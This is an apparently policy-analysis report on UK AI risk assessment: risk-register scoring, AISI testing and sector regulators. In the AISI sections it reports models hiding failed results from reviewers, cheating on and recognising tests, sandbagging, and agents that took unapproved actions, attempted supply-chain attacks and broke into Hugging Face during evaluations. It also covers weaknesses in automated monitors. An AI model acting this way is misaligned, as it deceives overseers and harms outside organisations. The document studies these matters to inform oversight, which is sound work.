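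In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK Government says that it assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. It scores impact from 1 to 5 (minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, so a risk can be rated catastrophic even if it does little damage to the environment.

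The scenario for a future pandemic, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The government gives it a likelihood of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance in five years, and an impact of 5. One of the new entries for 2026 is an attack on a water company. Destructive software leaves the company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery takes several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* puts the impact at moderate, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and losses of hundreds of millions of pounds.

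A score can change because officials understand a risk better, even if the danger has not grown. In 2026 the government raised the impact rating of a water supply failure to catastrophic after analysis showed that it would disrupt other essential services far more than officials had thought. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool and not a prediction, so it is best read as a list of what emergency planners should be ready for.

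### What the national documents say about AI

The guide to the 2026 register treats AI mainly as something that alters other risks. The UK Government says in the guide that it "continues to monitor" how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the listed risks, and gives cyber attacks as its example. The guide lists the country's most significant risks, including pandemics, power cuts, flooding, war and the failure of digital systems, but none is an AI system acting on its own. The new risk of "digital resilience failure" comes from the global IT outage of July 2024.

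AI's place in the national system has been ambiguous from the start. It first appeared in the 2023 register, where the government described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute", Tech Monitor reported. The Cabinet Office said in the same register that it was leaving chronic risks out of the main list, to keep the document usable for emergency planners, and was setting up a separate process for those risks.

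That process led to the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that probability scores work less well for systemic risks that last for years. They gathered evidence from published research and had experts challenge it, held workshops on how each risk might develop, and mapped how the risks affect one another. The UK Government published the results as short chapters without likelihood or impact scores.

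The AI chapter concentrates on frontier AI and covers biased decisions, the deliberate corruption of training data, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and tax revenue, and an arms race between states. It links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not mention loss of control, and the closest it comes is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. Jarvis referred the MP to this analysis when he explained how the government handled AI, but the chapter does not cover the subject of the MP's question.

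The analysis is also a snapshot, which the government plans to replace only at some point before the end of this Parliament. That may be often enough for biodiversity loss or an ageing population, but the AI chapter came out a year before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so a reader who relied on it in December 2026 would not learn of them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of the scoring rules.

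Suppose experts believe there is a 1.5% chance each year of an incident in which AI agents disrupt essential services and 2,000 people die. To score it, officials have to convert the yearly chance to the register's five-year period. The chance of getting through one year without an incident is 98.5%. If the years are independent and the risk stays constant, the chance of getting through five is 0.985 multiplied by itself five times, or about 92.7%. That leaves a 7.3% chance of at least one incident. In general, for a yearly probability p and a period of n years:

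chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 7.3% chance falls in the 5–25% band and scores 4. If a criminal had deliberately set the agents loose, officials would count the same incident as malicious and use the two-year period. The chance would then be 3.0% and the score 3, even though the yearly chance was the same. With AI agents, it may be unclear for some time whether anyone intended the harm, so the choice of period is less obvious than for a flood or a bomb.

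We can compare this risk, A, with two others, assuming officials rate all three as catastrophic. A scenario's expected deaths are its chance of happening multiplied by the number of people who would die in it.

| Invented risk | Yearly chance | Chance over five years | Likelihood score | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 7.3% | 4 | 2,000 | About 146 |
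| B | 5% | 22.6% | 4 | 200,000 | About 45,200 |
| C | 0.9% | 4.4% | 3 | 200,000 | About 8,800 |

A and B occupy the same square of the matrix, but the expected harm from B is about 310 times greater. A factor of about three comes from the width of the likelihood band, and a factor of a hundred comes from the impact scale, whose top label covers both ordinary catastrophes and far worse disasters. C looks less serious than A because its likelihood score is lower, but its expected harm is 60 times greater than A's.

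This matters less to emergency planners, who need to know what to prepare for and would want a plan for all three. It is a serious problem for anyone who uses the matrix to decide where to spend the next million pounds. Narrower bands would help only if the estimates were good enough to place each risk in the right band, and for AI they are not. It would be better for officials to record the range of estimates and a rough figure for deaths beside each score, so that a minister could see that B was in a different class from A.

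### Why loss of control fits this method badly

Officials estimate the likelihood of floods partly by counting past floods, but people disagree about what to count as a loss of control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. By that definition, it has never happened. The Cabinet Office's broader wording, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, arguably covers some of the incidents of summer 2026. The past frequency is therefore zero or several a year, depending on the definition.

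Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into the same difficulty. Its researchers found that some definitions include failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. They gave up on definitions and instead extracted 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works. A lead department would have to choose one reasonable worst case from this range, and that choice would largely determine the score.

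When there is no past frequency to go by, officials can ask experts how likely a risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if governments and companies carried on as they were. On the UK's scale, 10% over five years would score 4, the same as a pandemic. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results, each expert had 100 points to divide among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Dividing points this way is more informative than choosing a single square in a matrix because it keeps the small chance of disaster separate from the larger chance of something mild.

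The figures still need careful handling. The published results are averages, which a few very worried experts can raise. The survey counted either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and the loss is much easier to imagine than the deaths. It also wasn't about the UK. But it does show that asking experts produces usable numbers, and that these can be high enough to place AI near the top of a national list.

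A second difficulty is that the probability may be changing fast. Narayan told MPs that, in AISI's tests since late 2024, the length of cyber tasks the best models could master had doubled every five months, and that the latest models were well above that trend. Capability is only one part of the risk, and better safeguards could offset it. But the conversion from one year to five assumes that the danger stays constant. In another invented case, the yearly chance is 1% now. If it stays at 1%, the five-year chance is 4.9%, which scores 3. If it doubles each year, to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the five-year chance is 28%, which scores 5, even though the risk today is the same. The government already uses a shorter period for malicious threats because they change quickly, and the same reasoning applies to AI even when nobody intends harm.

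The third difficulty is that risks can share a cause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five essential services each have a 2% chance of a serious AI failure in the next five years. If the failures were independent, the chance of all five happening would be about three in a billion. If all five services used the same model and a flaw in that model was the only possible cause of failure, the chance would be 2%. A register that gives each service its own entry and owner would list five modest risks but omit the more serious risk of all five failing together. CAIRF's work on mapping causes is the right response, provided its findings reach the people who score the national list.

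These objections also apply to other risks. The National Risk Register includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, and past frequency is little help in estimating how likely either is. Officials still score both, using expert judgement. AI differs because it combines a disputed definition with a danger that could grow or shrink severalfold within the assessment period.

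### Acute or chronic

The choice of label affects how government prepares for a risk. An acute risk in the national assessment gets a lead department, a written scenario, a score that outside experts challenge, and response plans. If it is catastrophic, it also gets the kind of central plan that the UK Government described to the Covid-19 Inquiry. A chronic risk gets a chapter of analysis, and the owners of acute risks have to consider how it affects their risks.

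One argument for listing loss of control as an acute risk is that an outbreak of uncontrolled AI agents would meet the government's own definition of one. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that responding to a major incident of this kind would require new expertise and capabilities, and it is odd to prepare for such an emergency without listing it. There is also some political support for a change. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) found that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be, though this does little to show whether the risk can be scored.

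Better evidence on that point comes from Australia, where researchers, with the help of 64 experts, applied the UK's national risk method to five AI threats, including unreliable actions by AI agents. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports their conclusion that general-purpose AI poses risks to national security and that current measures against them are inadequate. The exercise shows that experts can use the method to score AI threats, but it cannot show that their scores were right.

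The main argument for keeping AI classed as a chronic risk is that an acute score would be little better than a guess. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, considers it uncertain how likely loss of control is or how much harm it would do. A precise-looking score could mislead ministers, and it would soon be out of date. Listing AI as an acute risk could also lead to double counting, because the register already has entries for cyber attacks and for the failure of digital systems, and an incident with AI agents would probably look like one or both. The government prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, so a hospital's plan for losing its computers would already partly cover a loss caused by AI.

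That last point is strong, but AI agents that were still running could resist repairs, unlike the cause of an ordinary IT failure. The people best able to stop them might also work for a company abroad, and a plan for a broken computer system does not cover whom officials should call in that case.

A single worst-case scenario can also mislead planners, as happened with Covid-19. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the pandemic scenario was based on influenza, and that officials have since widened the approach to include all five routes by which diseases spread. An entry for loss of control over AI could mislead them in the same way if it focused on one kind of incident. After Covid-19, officials kept pandemics on the register and improved the scenario, and they could do the same with an entry for loss of control.

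The government could class some AI risks as chronic and others as acute, as it already does in other areas. It treats climate change as chronic and heatwaves as acute, and antimicrobial resistance as chronic and disease outbreaks as acute. AI's effects on jobs, trust and inequality would stay in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and the national list would gain one narrow acute scenario, such as agents that spread through outside networks and disrupt an essential service faster than their operators can shut them down. If the score is uncertain, the government should give a range and revise it often rather than leave the entry out, because without an entry no department has to write the scenario or defend its assumptions to outside experts.

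Frequent revision requires knowing what to look for between editions of the register. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which list observable signs that an attack is becoming more likely and then watch for them. For loss of control, the signs might include AI agents that copy themselves to machines their operators do not control, or that hide their actions from monitoring software. CAIRF could agree in advance which signs would trigger a new assessment, so that the score could be updated before the next edition.

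## Model testing and forecasting as early warning

Officials need fresh evidence to update a risk score between editions of a register, and for frontier AI their main source is AISI's tests. In April 2026 one of those tests led to a public warning within days. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (techUK, 2026) reports that AISI found Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the American developer Anthropic, substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model it had tested before. On 15 April the Technology Secretary and a Cabinet Office minister wrote to company bosses. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), explained that the worst attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new models were becoming able to do work that used to need such rare expertise. The head of the NCSC also published a letter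 in the Financial Times. The Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event, according to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

### How a test becomes a warning

AISI first needs the developer to share the model for testing, if possible before release. It can test an open-weight model without permission because the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, but by then criminals can download them too.

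AISI then tests the model in areas chosen in advance. These include cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to work for long periods without help, the strength of the developer's safeguards, and the model's tendency to act against its operator's wishes. A score means little alone, so staff compare it with those of earlier models. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found, somewhat reassuringly, that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

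It is harder to judge what a score means outside the laboratory. A model may break into a mock network, but that doesn't show whether it could break into a water company with old software and a small security team. AISI and the NCSC have to work that out together, because AISI knows the model and the NCSC knows the country's defences. Officials then brief ministers, usually in private, and ministers decide whether to warn the public, spend money, press the model's developer or wait. MPs can be slow to get the same information. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

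### What AISI has found

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published by AISI on 1 December, reports a test on a cyber range, a mock computer network on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. The range simulated a company network that AISI staff had hardened against attack, without deliberately planting a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every run that finished, and did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

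The models had three advantages that a real attacker might lack. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in AISI's set-up gave them more initial access than intended. The result does not show that either model could take over a bank whose security team is watching. The comparison with earlier models is more informative, if they were tested under similar conditions. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations in April, on a small and weakly defended network, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second soon afterwards. Within eight months of that first success, models could reliably beat a hard network.

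AISI brings its results together in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025. By then it had tested more than 30 models and found that people could get round the safeguards of every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a skilled person would need. The doubling time that Narayan cited to MPs had shortened from an initial eight months to under five by February 2026, according to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

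| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest cyber tasks that models complete | Apprentice level, less than a year's experience (2023) | Expert level, typically over ten years' experience (2025) | AI Security Institute |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (2025) | AI Security Institute |
| Time for the length of cyber tasks to double | Eight months | Under five months (February 2026), and faster since | Woollacott |
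| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on cyber tasks | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | AI Security Institute |

A small change in doubling time makes a large difference to plans. If the length of tasks doubles every d months, then over m months:

growth in task length = 2^(m/d)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, it increases by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. If it doubles every five months, it increases by a factor of 5.3 in one year and about 28 in two. A department that based a two-year plan on the slower rate would, if the faster rate held, face models that could handle tasks about three and a half times as long as it had prepared for.

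These trends are less exact than they look. AISI says the doubling rate is based on a narrow set of tasks. It has also found that giving agents more computing power during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to be improving, so the trend partly reflects the testers' choices. But the cyber range results also suggest that ability is increasing, and they do not depend on fitting a curve.

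Ministers can roughly estimate how long they have to act from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can block a user who tries to attack a hospital, but nobody can withdraw an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. Burnham said in the hearing transcribed by Byrne that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The timing is consistent with attackers using open models but does not prove that they were.

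### What a test can miss

AISI's tests are most likely to underestimate what a model can do, because AISI may give the model too little computing power or time. But a test can also overestimate a model that cheats, meaning that it reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To know what a model did, staff have to read the record of the run as well as the score.

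Tests of how a model chooses to behave have a more basic weakness, which is that a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed test environment and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history. A model could also sandbag, meaning deliberately perform badly to seem less capable. In 2025 AISI ran an exercise to compare ten methods for detecting this.

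Testing can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. AISI disclosed the incident, and in October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it trusts. Between the disclosure and the investigation's publication, AISI tightened its test environment and measured the same behaviour in simulations. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in the simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

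An alarming test result is therefore stronger evidence for a minister than a reassuring one. A model that has broken into a hardened network can do so, at least in those conditions, whereas one that has behaved well throughout a week of tests may be safe or may have detected that it was being tested.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

In their four-page letter to the Prime Minister, de Zoete and Burnikell combined these findings with evidence from inside the AI companies. They argued that the companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development, and that the methods for controlling those models were not good enough for more capable ones. Each was a concern alone, and together they meant that AI systems might do more of the development, and development might accelerate, while people became less able to monitor those systems.

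The evidence for the first claim came largely from the companies. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the letter, OpenAI also said that each researcher directed almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Using the companies' internal data, the evaluation group METR estimated that this use of AI was making models improve about twice as fast.

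The directors could support the second claim with AISI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and it suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When AISI asked it to check another model's work for known safety violations, it missed them 19% of the time, and 51% of the time when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, Faisal reports. The higher figure is worrying because reading a model's reasoning should make violations easier to spot. Perhaps the reasoning contained excuses that the checking model accepted.

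Companies increasingly depend on automated checking because AI agents produce more work than people can read. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and its automated monitor flagged some 100,000 records of their work. People reviewed about 50 of those records. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 2,000 working days to read all the flagged records.

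The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go and whether it would reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement. They were just as unsure of their central conclusion about oversight, but much more confident that developers have "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as intended. This difference in confidence is reasonable because the weaknesses of current safety methods are visible in tests, while the pace of future research is a forecast.

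Other experts are divided on that forecast. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on a workshop that the Washington research group held in July 2025, sets out disagreements over how far AI research could be automated and the assumptions behind those disagreements. The AI Security Institute's own *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, gives reasons to expect some restraint. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and progress could slow down as well as speed up. The share of work that AI "leads" is also a poor guide to speed, since a company may delegate the easy quarter of its research to AI and still have to wait for people to do the rest.

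The letter mainly described the problem and left the Prime Minister to decide how to respond. Neither Faisal nor The Straits Times mentions the directors asking for new legal powers or a halt to development. AISI put practical steps in the primer, which covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public follow the trend.

### What Burnham did with it

Burnham published the letter, set up the AI Cabinet Committee and proposed four guardrails for international agreement. People would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and intervene; developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts would check how developers manage risks; and AI would serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies.

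Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these ideas as a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14–15 December, and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies. He also ordered an investigation into the attack on the work and pensions ministry and promised a national cyber plan for 9 December.

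Burnham was probably already alarmed before the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before it was dated, and he told MPs that people in the industry had been saying that governments needed to step in. AISI began in a similar way. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak recalled a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. The letter gave Burnham a warning from his own experts that he could publish, which carries more weight with MPs and other governments than a private call with a company that sells AI.

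His domestic measures mostly dealt with a different danger from the one in the letter. Better cyber defences help against people who use AI to attack British networks, but they do little about a company in California whose AI systems are designing their successors. For that danger, he relied on persuasion and diplomacy. He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle kept doubling every five months, it would be about five times greater by then.

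### Scenarios and monitoring

Tests show what existing models can do. To look further ahead, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and long-term trends, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, published in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The scenarios differ in five unpredictable factors: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how states relate to one another. They were meant to let officials check whether a policy would work in very different futures. They were not forecasts, and the office gave no probabilities.

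In one scenario, highly capable but unpredictable open models cause harm through misuse and accidents. In another, businesses automate jobs and face a public backlash. In a third, many moderately capable systems are in wide use, and the supply of tools made for crime is growing. In the fourth, highly capable systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be so general that nobody can test it for every use. In the last, AI falls short of expectations.

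By late 2026, the last of the 2030 scenarios looked wrong about capability, although it also described businesses struggling to use AI. The fourth was closest on testing, since AISI was struggling to evaluate models that recognised its tests. AI-assisted crime resembled the third, and the first had become more plausible because open models were lagging less. Parts of several scenarios had come true, as should have been expected, but years early. An official who had planned for them to happen in 2030 would have prepared too late. Scenarios, like the register, would be more useful with agreed warning signs and a date for checking them.

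AISI has also commissioned forecasting on narrower subjects. In 2024 it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about whether AI would automate their own work and how to measure it. In May 2026 AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, on how oversight could get worse. Earlier public work had therefore addressed the subjects of both main claims in the November letter, in one case more than two years before. By November AISI also had figures from inside the companies, and the prime minister was paying attention.

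Another slow method is to watch how people use AI after release. For a study published in spring 2026, AISI analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform. These tools are software that lets an agent do things such as search a database or send a message. This method can reveal a shift that no laboratory test would show, such as agents moving into new and more sensitive work. But a list of tools measures use only indirectly, and it is unlikely to include tools that criminals or AI companies build for themselves.

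### Where a warning can fail

Early warning can fail if AISI does not get access to the model. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and Burnham was asked about it in the Commons. That same month, the White House asked American developers to withhold models from AISI. Access had also been a problem earlier in the year, for users as well as testers. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes the alarm among AI thinkers outside the US when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, another Anthropic model.

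Developers can also control what outsiders publish. At the November hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect trade secrets or security, but readers cannot tell which ones do.

Even when AISI has access to a model, it can publish its findings after the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, and AISI published its cyber range result on 1 December. Ministers may have heard sooner, since the directors used other tests of the same model in their letter. Companies that needed to strengthen their networks had to wait about two weeks for the result, though the safeguards on the public version gave them some protection.

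The larger gap is before release. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before outside testers see them, and may never release some of them, according to ai-monitor's account of the letter. This mattered little when models could harm people only through their users, but a model can now help to build its successor or escape from a test without the public knowing it exists. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were working inside an OpenAI evaluation, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Tests timed to a product launch come too late for this kind of risk, though AISI has some view of what happens inside the companies because it attacks their internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses.

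### The case for voluntary access

Despite these failures, voluntary arrangements have given AISI access and cooperation that a law might not. Anthropic let it examine an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release. OpenAI's models ran on the December cyber range with their safeguards off, which outsiders cannot normally arrange. AISI has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and worked with Anthropic on how attackers could corrupt a model's training data. Engineers who trust the testers may mention a problem that no official would have known to ask about, whereas a company facing a legal demand has good reason to let its lawyers decide what to send.

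Voluntary access also suits a field in which the right tests change every few months. A statute written in 2024, for example, would probably have included little about AI agents that recognise when they are being tested. In October 2026 AISI published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate models, and said it would develop better practices with industry (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

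These are good reasons to keep cooperation, but not to rely on it alone. Companies volunteer less information when they have something to hide, which is when early warning matters most. Ministers could keep the voluntary arrangements for deep research and still require companies by law to provide a small amount of basic information, such as prompt notice of a serious incident.

### No agreed trigger

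The government has published no threshold at which a finding by AISI obliges anyone to act. In April, a result on Mythos Preview led to a ministerial letter within days. In November, a letter warning about AI research led to a Cabinet committee within one day. The May report on oversight led to no response on that scale, although it dealt with much the same problem as half of the November letter. The response depended on who was prime minister, what else was in the news and whether a cyber attack had hit a government department that week.

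Developers set their own thresholds. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI said its December result supported the rating. But OpenAI can change these categories, and they determine only OpenAI's response, not the British government's. The UK already uses fixed levels for other threats. When the national terrorism threat level rises, public bodies review their security without anyone first having to persuade a minister.

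There are fair objections to copying this for AI. Tests go out of date quickly, and a threshold based on AISI's hardest cyber range would have been crossed as soon as it was written. A model that detects signs of testing could underperform to stay below the threshold. Most seriously, penalties for bad scores would give developers a reason to stop sharing their models.

The government could avoid much of that last problem if the trigger committed the government, rather than the company, to act. It could decide in advance that, after a model's first full takeover of a hardened network, the NCSC would warn the operators of essential services within two days, the risk owner would review the score in the register within two weeks, and the AI Cabinet Committee would meet and record its decision, even if that was to do nothing. None of this would punish the developer, which would therefore have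 less reason to withhold its next model. These commitments would also address a worry that Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, described to The Star in May about how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond to it.

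## How the central units work with sector regulators

AISI can warn ministers that a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, but neither AISI nor CAIRF can make a bank or a hospital act on that warning. In the UK that power belongs mostly to sector regulators, which can inspect the organisations they supervise, demand changes and impose penalties. Warnings from the central units therefore protect the public only if regulators receive them in time and have power over the organisations that need to act.

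Under the 2023 white paper, regulators deal with AI within their existing remits, and central government looks for risks that fall between them. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the Lords' Communications and Digital Select Committee, in *Large language models* (2023), that the regulators were "the teeth" of the system. The Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) would liaise between them and advise them on building their skills. Its early staff included AI forecasters and people from the regulators. The Bishop of Leeds, a member of the committee, gave a good reason for having such a team when he said that regulators had told the committee they could deal with future developments but had no idea what those would be.

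### Five principles without a legal duty

DSIT gave the regulators five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, the system should work reliably and resist tampering, and the bank should be able to explain its decisions. The bank should also treat applicants fairly, someone there should answer for the results, and rejected applicants should be able to challenge the decision. Equality, data protection and financial law already require much of this, so the principles mainly give regulators a common vocabulary.

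Regulators have no legal duty to apply the government's AI principles. Many people who responded to the government's consultation saw benefits in such a duty, though some accepted that starting without one would leave useful room to adjust. DSIT decided in February 2024 that it needed this flexibility while the system was still developing, and promised to reconsider based on regulators' published plans and a review of their powers. That was a reasonable choice for a fast-moving technology, but a regulator short of staff will put its statutory duties ahead of the principles because a court can enforce those duties.

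### What came of the links between them

In February 2024 DSIT announced several measures to link the regulators to central government. It had written to 14 of them, including the Bank of England, the medicines regulator, the nuclear regulator and the schools inspectorate, asking each to publish its approach to AI by 30 April. The regulators were to describe the risks in their fields, what they were doing about them, whether they had the right skills, and their plans for the next 12 months. DSIT left the form and substance to the regulators, which made it easier for them to reply but harder to compare the answers or combine them into a national picture.

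DSIT also promised that by spring 2024 it would set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators to share knowledge and coordinate their work. It offered £10 million for research and practical tools, because some regulators were much less prepared for AI than others. An equal split among the 14 regulators would have given each about £700,000, enough to hire a few specialists but far too little to build a team like AISI's. In February 2026 Narayan mentioned a newer AI capability fund, run through the Regulatory Innovation Office. He was worried that offenders would automate faster than the people trying to stop them.

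The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four regulators for communications, competition, financial conduct and data protection. DSIT funded its pilot AI and Digital Hub, where a company could get advice from all four before launching a new product. This helps a start-up that doesn't know whose rules apply. The hub does less to find risks that no regulator covers, and ten of the 14 regulators that DSIT wrote to are outside the forum.

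The review of gaps in regulators' powers mattered most, because DSIT's decision on a legal duty partly depended on it. Narayan gave evidence on this to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, reminded him that its predecessor had asked for a gap analysis in 2023. Narayan replied that he had not seen any single analysis of the gaps. He also could not tell her whether regulators outside his own department had reviewed theirs, although the government had asked 14 regulators to assess their risks and skills two years earlier. A general election and a change of government soon after the April 2024 deadline may explain the weak follow-up.

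Narayan defended a different method, starting from a harm and asking whether existing law covers it. His example was AI chatbots. The Online Safety Act covers services where users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that was none of these could fall outside it. Ministers found the gap and asked Parliament for powers to close it. The method succeeded in this case, and was quicker than a survey of the whole economy would have been. However, it works best for harms that people are already suffering and complaining about. People are unlikely to complain about a model that could take over a water company's network but hasn't yet. When Onwurah asked how the government found gaps, Narayan cited public feedback, civil society groups and the regular reviews in each regulatory regime. He did not mention CAIRF or its register, which DSIT had wanted partly for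 this purpose and which officials had once planned to publish.

The July 2026 reorganisation has mixed effects on these links. In February Narayan was a junior minister who could speak only for DSIT, and he is now better placed to ask every department for a gap analysis. But the only regulator he could say AISI talked to regularly was Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. AISI is no longer in the same department as the officials who work on online safety policy, because it has moved to the Cabinet Office and they have moved to the culture department.

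### Finance

Finance is a favourable test of the sector approach, because its regulators have strong powers and have worked on AI for years. The Bank of England watches for threats to the whole financial system and supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised the authorities' approach as "wait and see". The committee wanted stress tests specific to AI, and it wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under financial supervision by the end of 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury agreed with the MPs that safe adoption of AI offered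 significant opportunities.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the criticism in her reply to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), and listed what the Bank had done. The PRA issued principles in 2023 for how banks should manage the risks of any model they rely on, including AI, and made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, was monitoring AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in trading, dependence on AI suppliers, and the changing cyber threat. The Bank and the FCA also run a survey of firms every two years and an AI Consortium of firms and experts. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* for October 2025 list officials from the Treasury, Ofcom and the data protection regulator alongside staff from Amazon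 Web Services and Microsoft.

This is more work than most regulators could manage. But much of the AI-specific work on Breeden's list is monitoring, discussion and voluntary guidance, so the committee's description was unfair about effort but more accurate about new requirements. Breeden answered that existing rules already apply to AI and that firms had told the Bank they liked this approach. She offered less on stress tests than MPs had asked for. The Bank was working through scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, which would inform its ordinary stress tests, and was adding AI to its cyber exercises. It was also simulating AI trading agents to learn when they might all sell at once and make a market fall worse.

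When Breeden wrote on 1 April 2026, the Financial Policy Committee had just concluded that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, though the risk could grow quickly. Within days, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was far better at cyber attack than earlier models. This was a different risk, because criminals with a similar model could attack British banks whether or not the banks had adopted Mythos.

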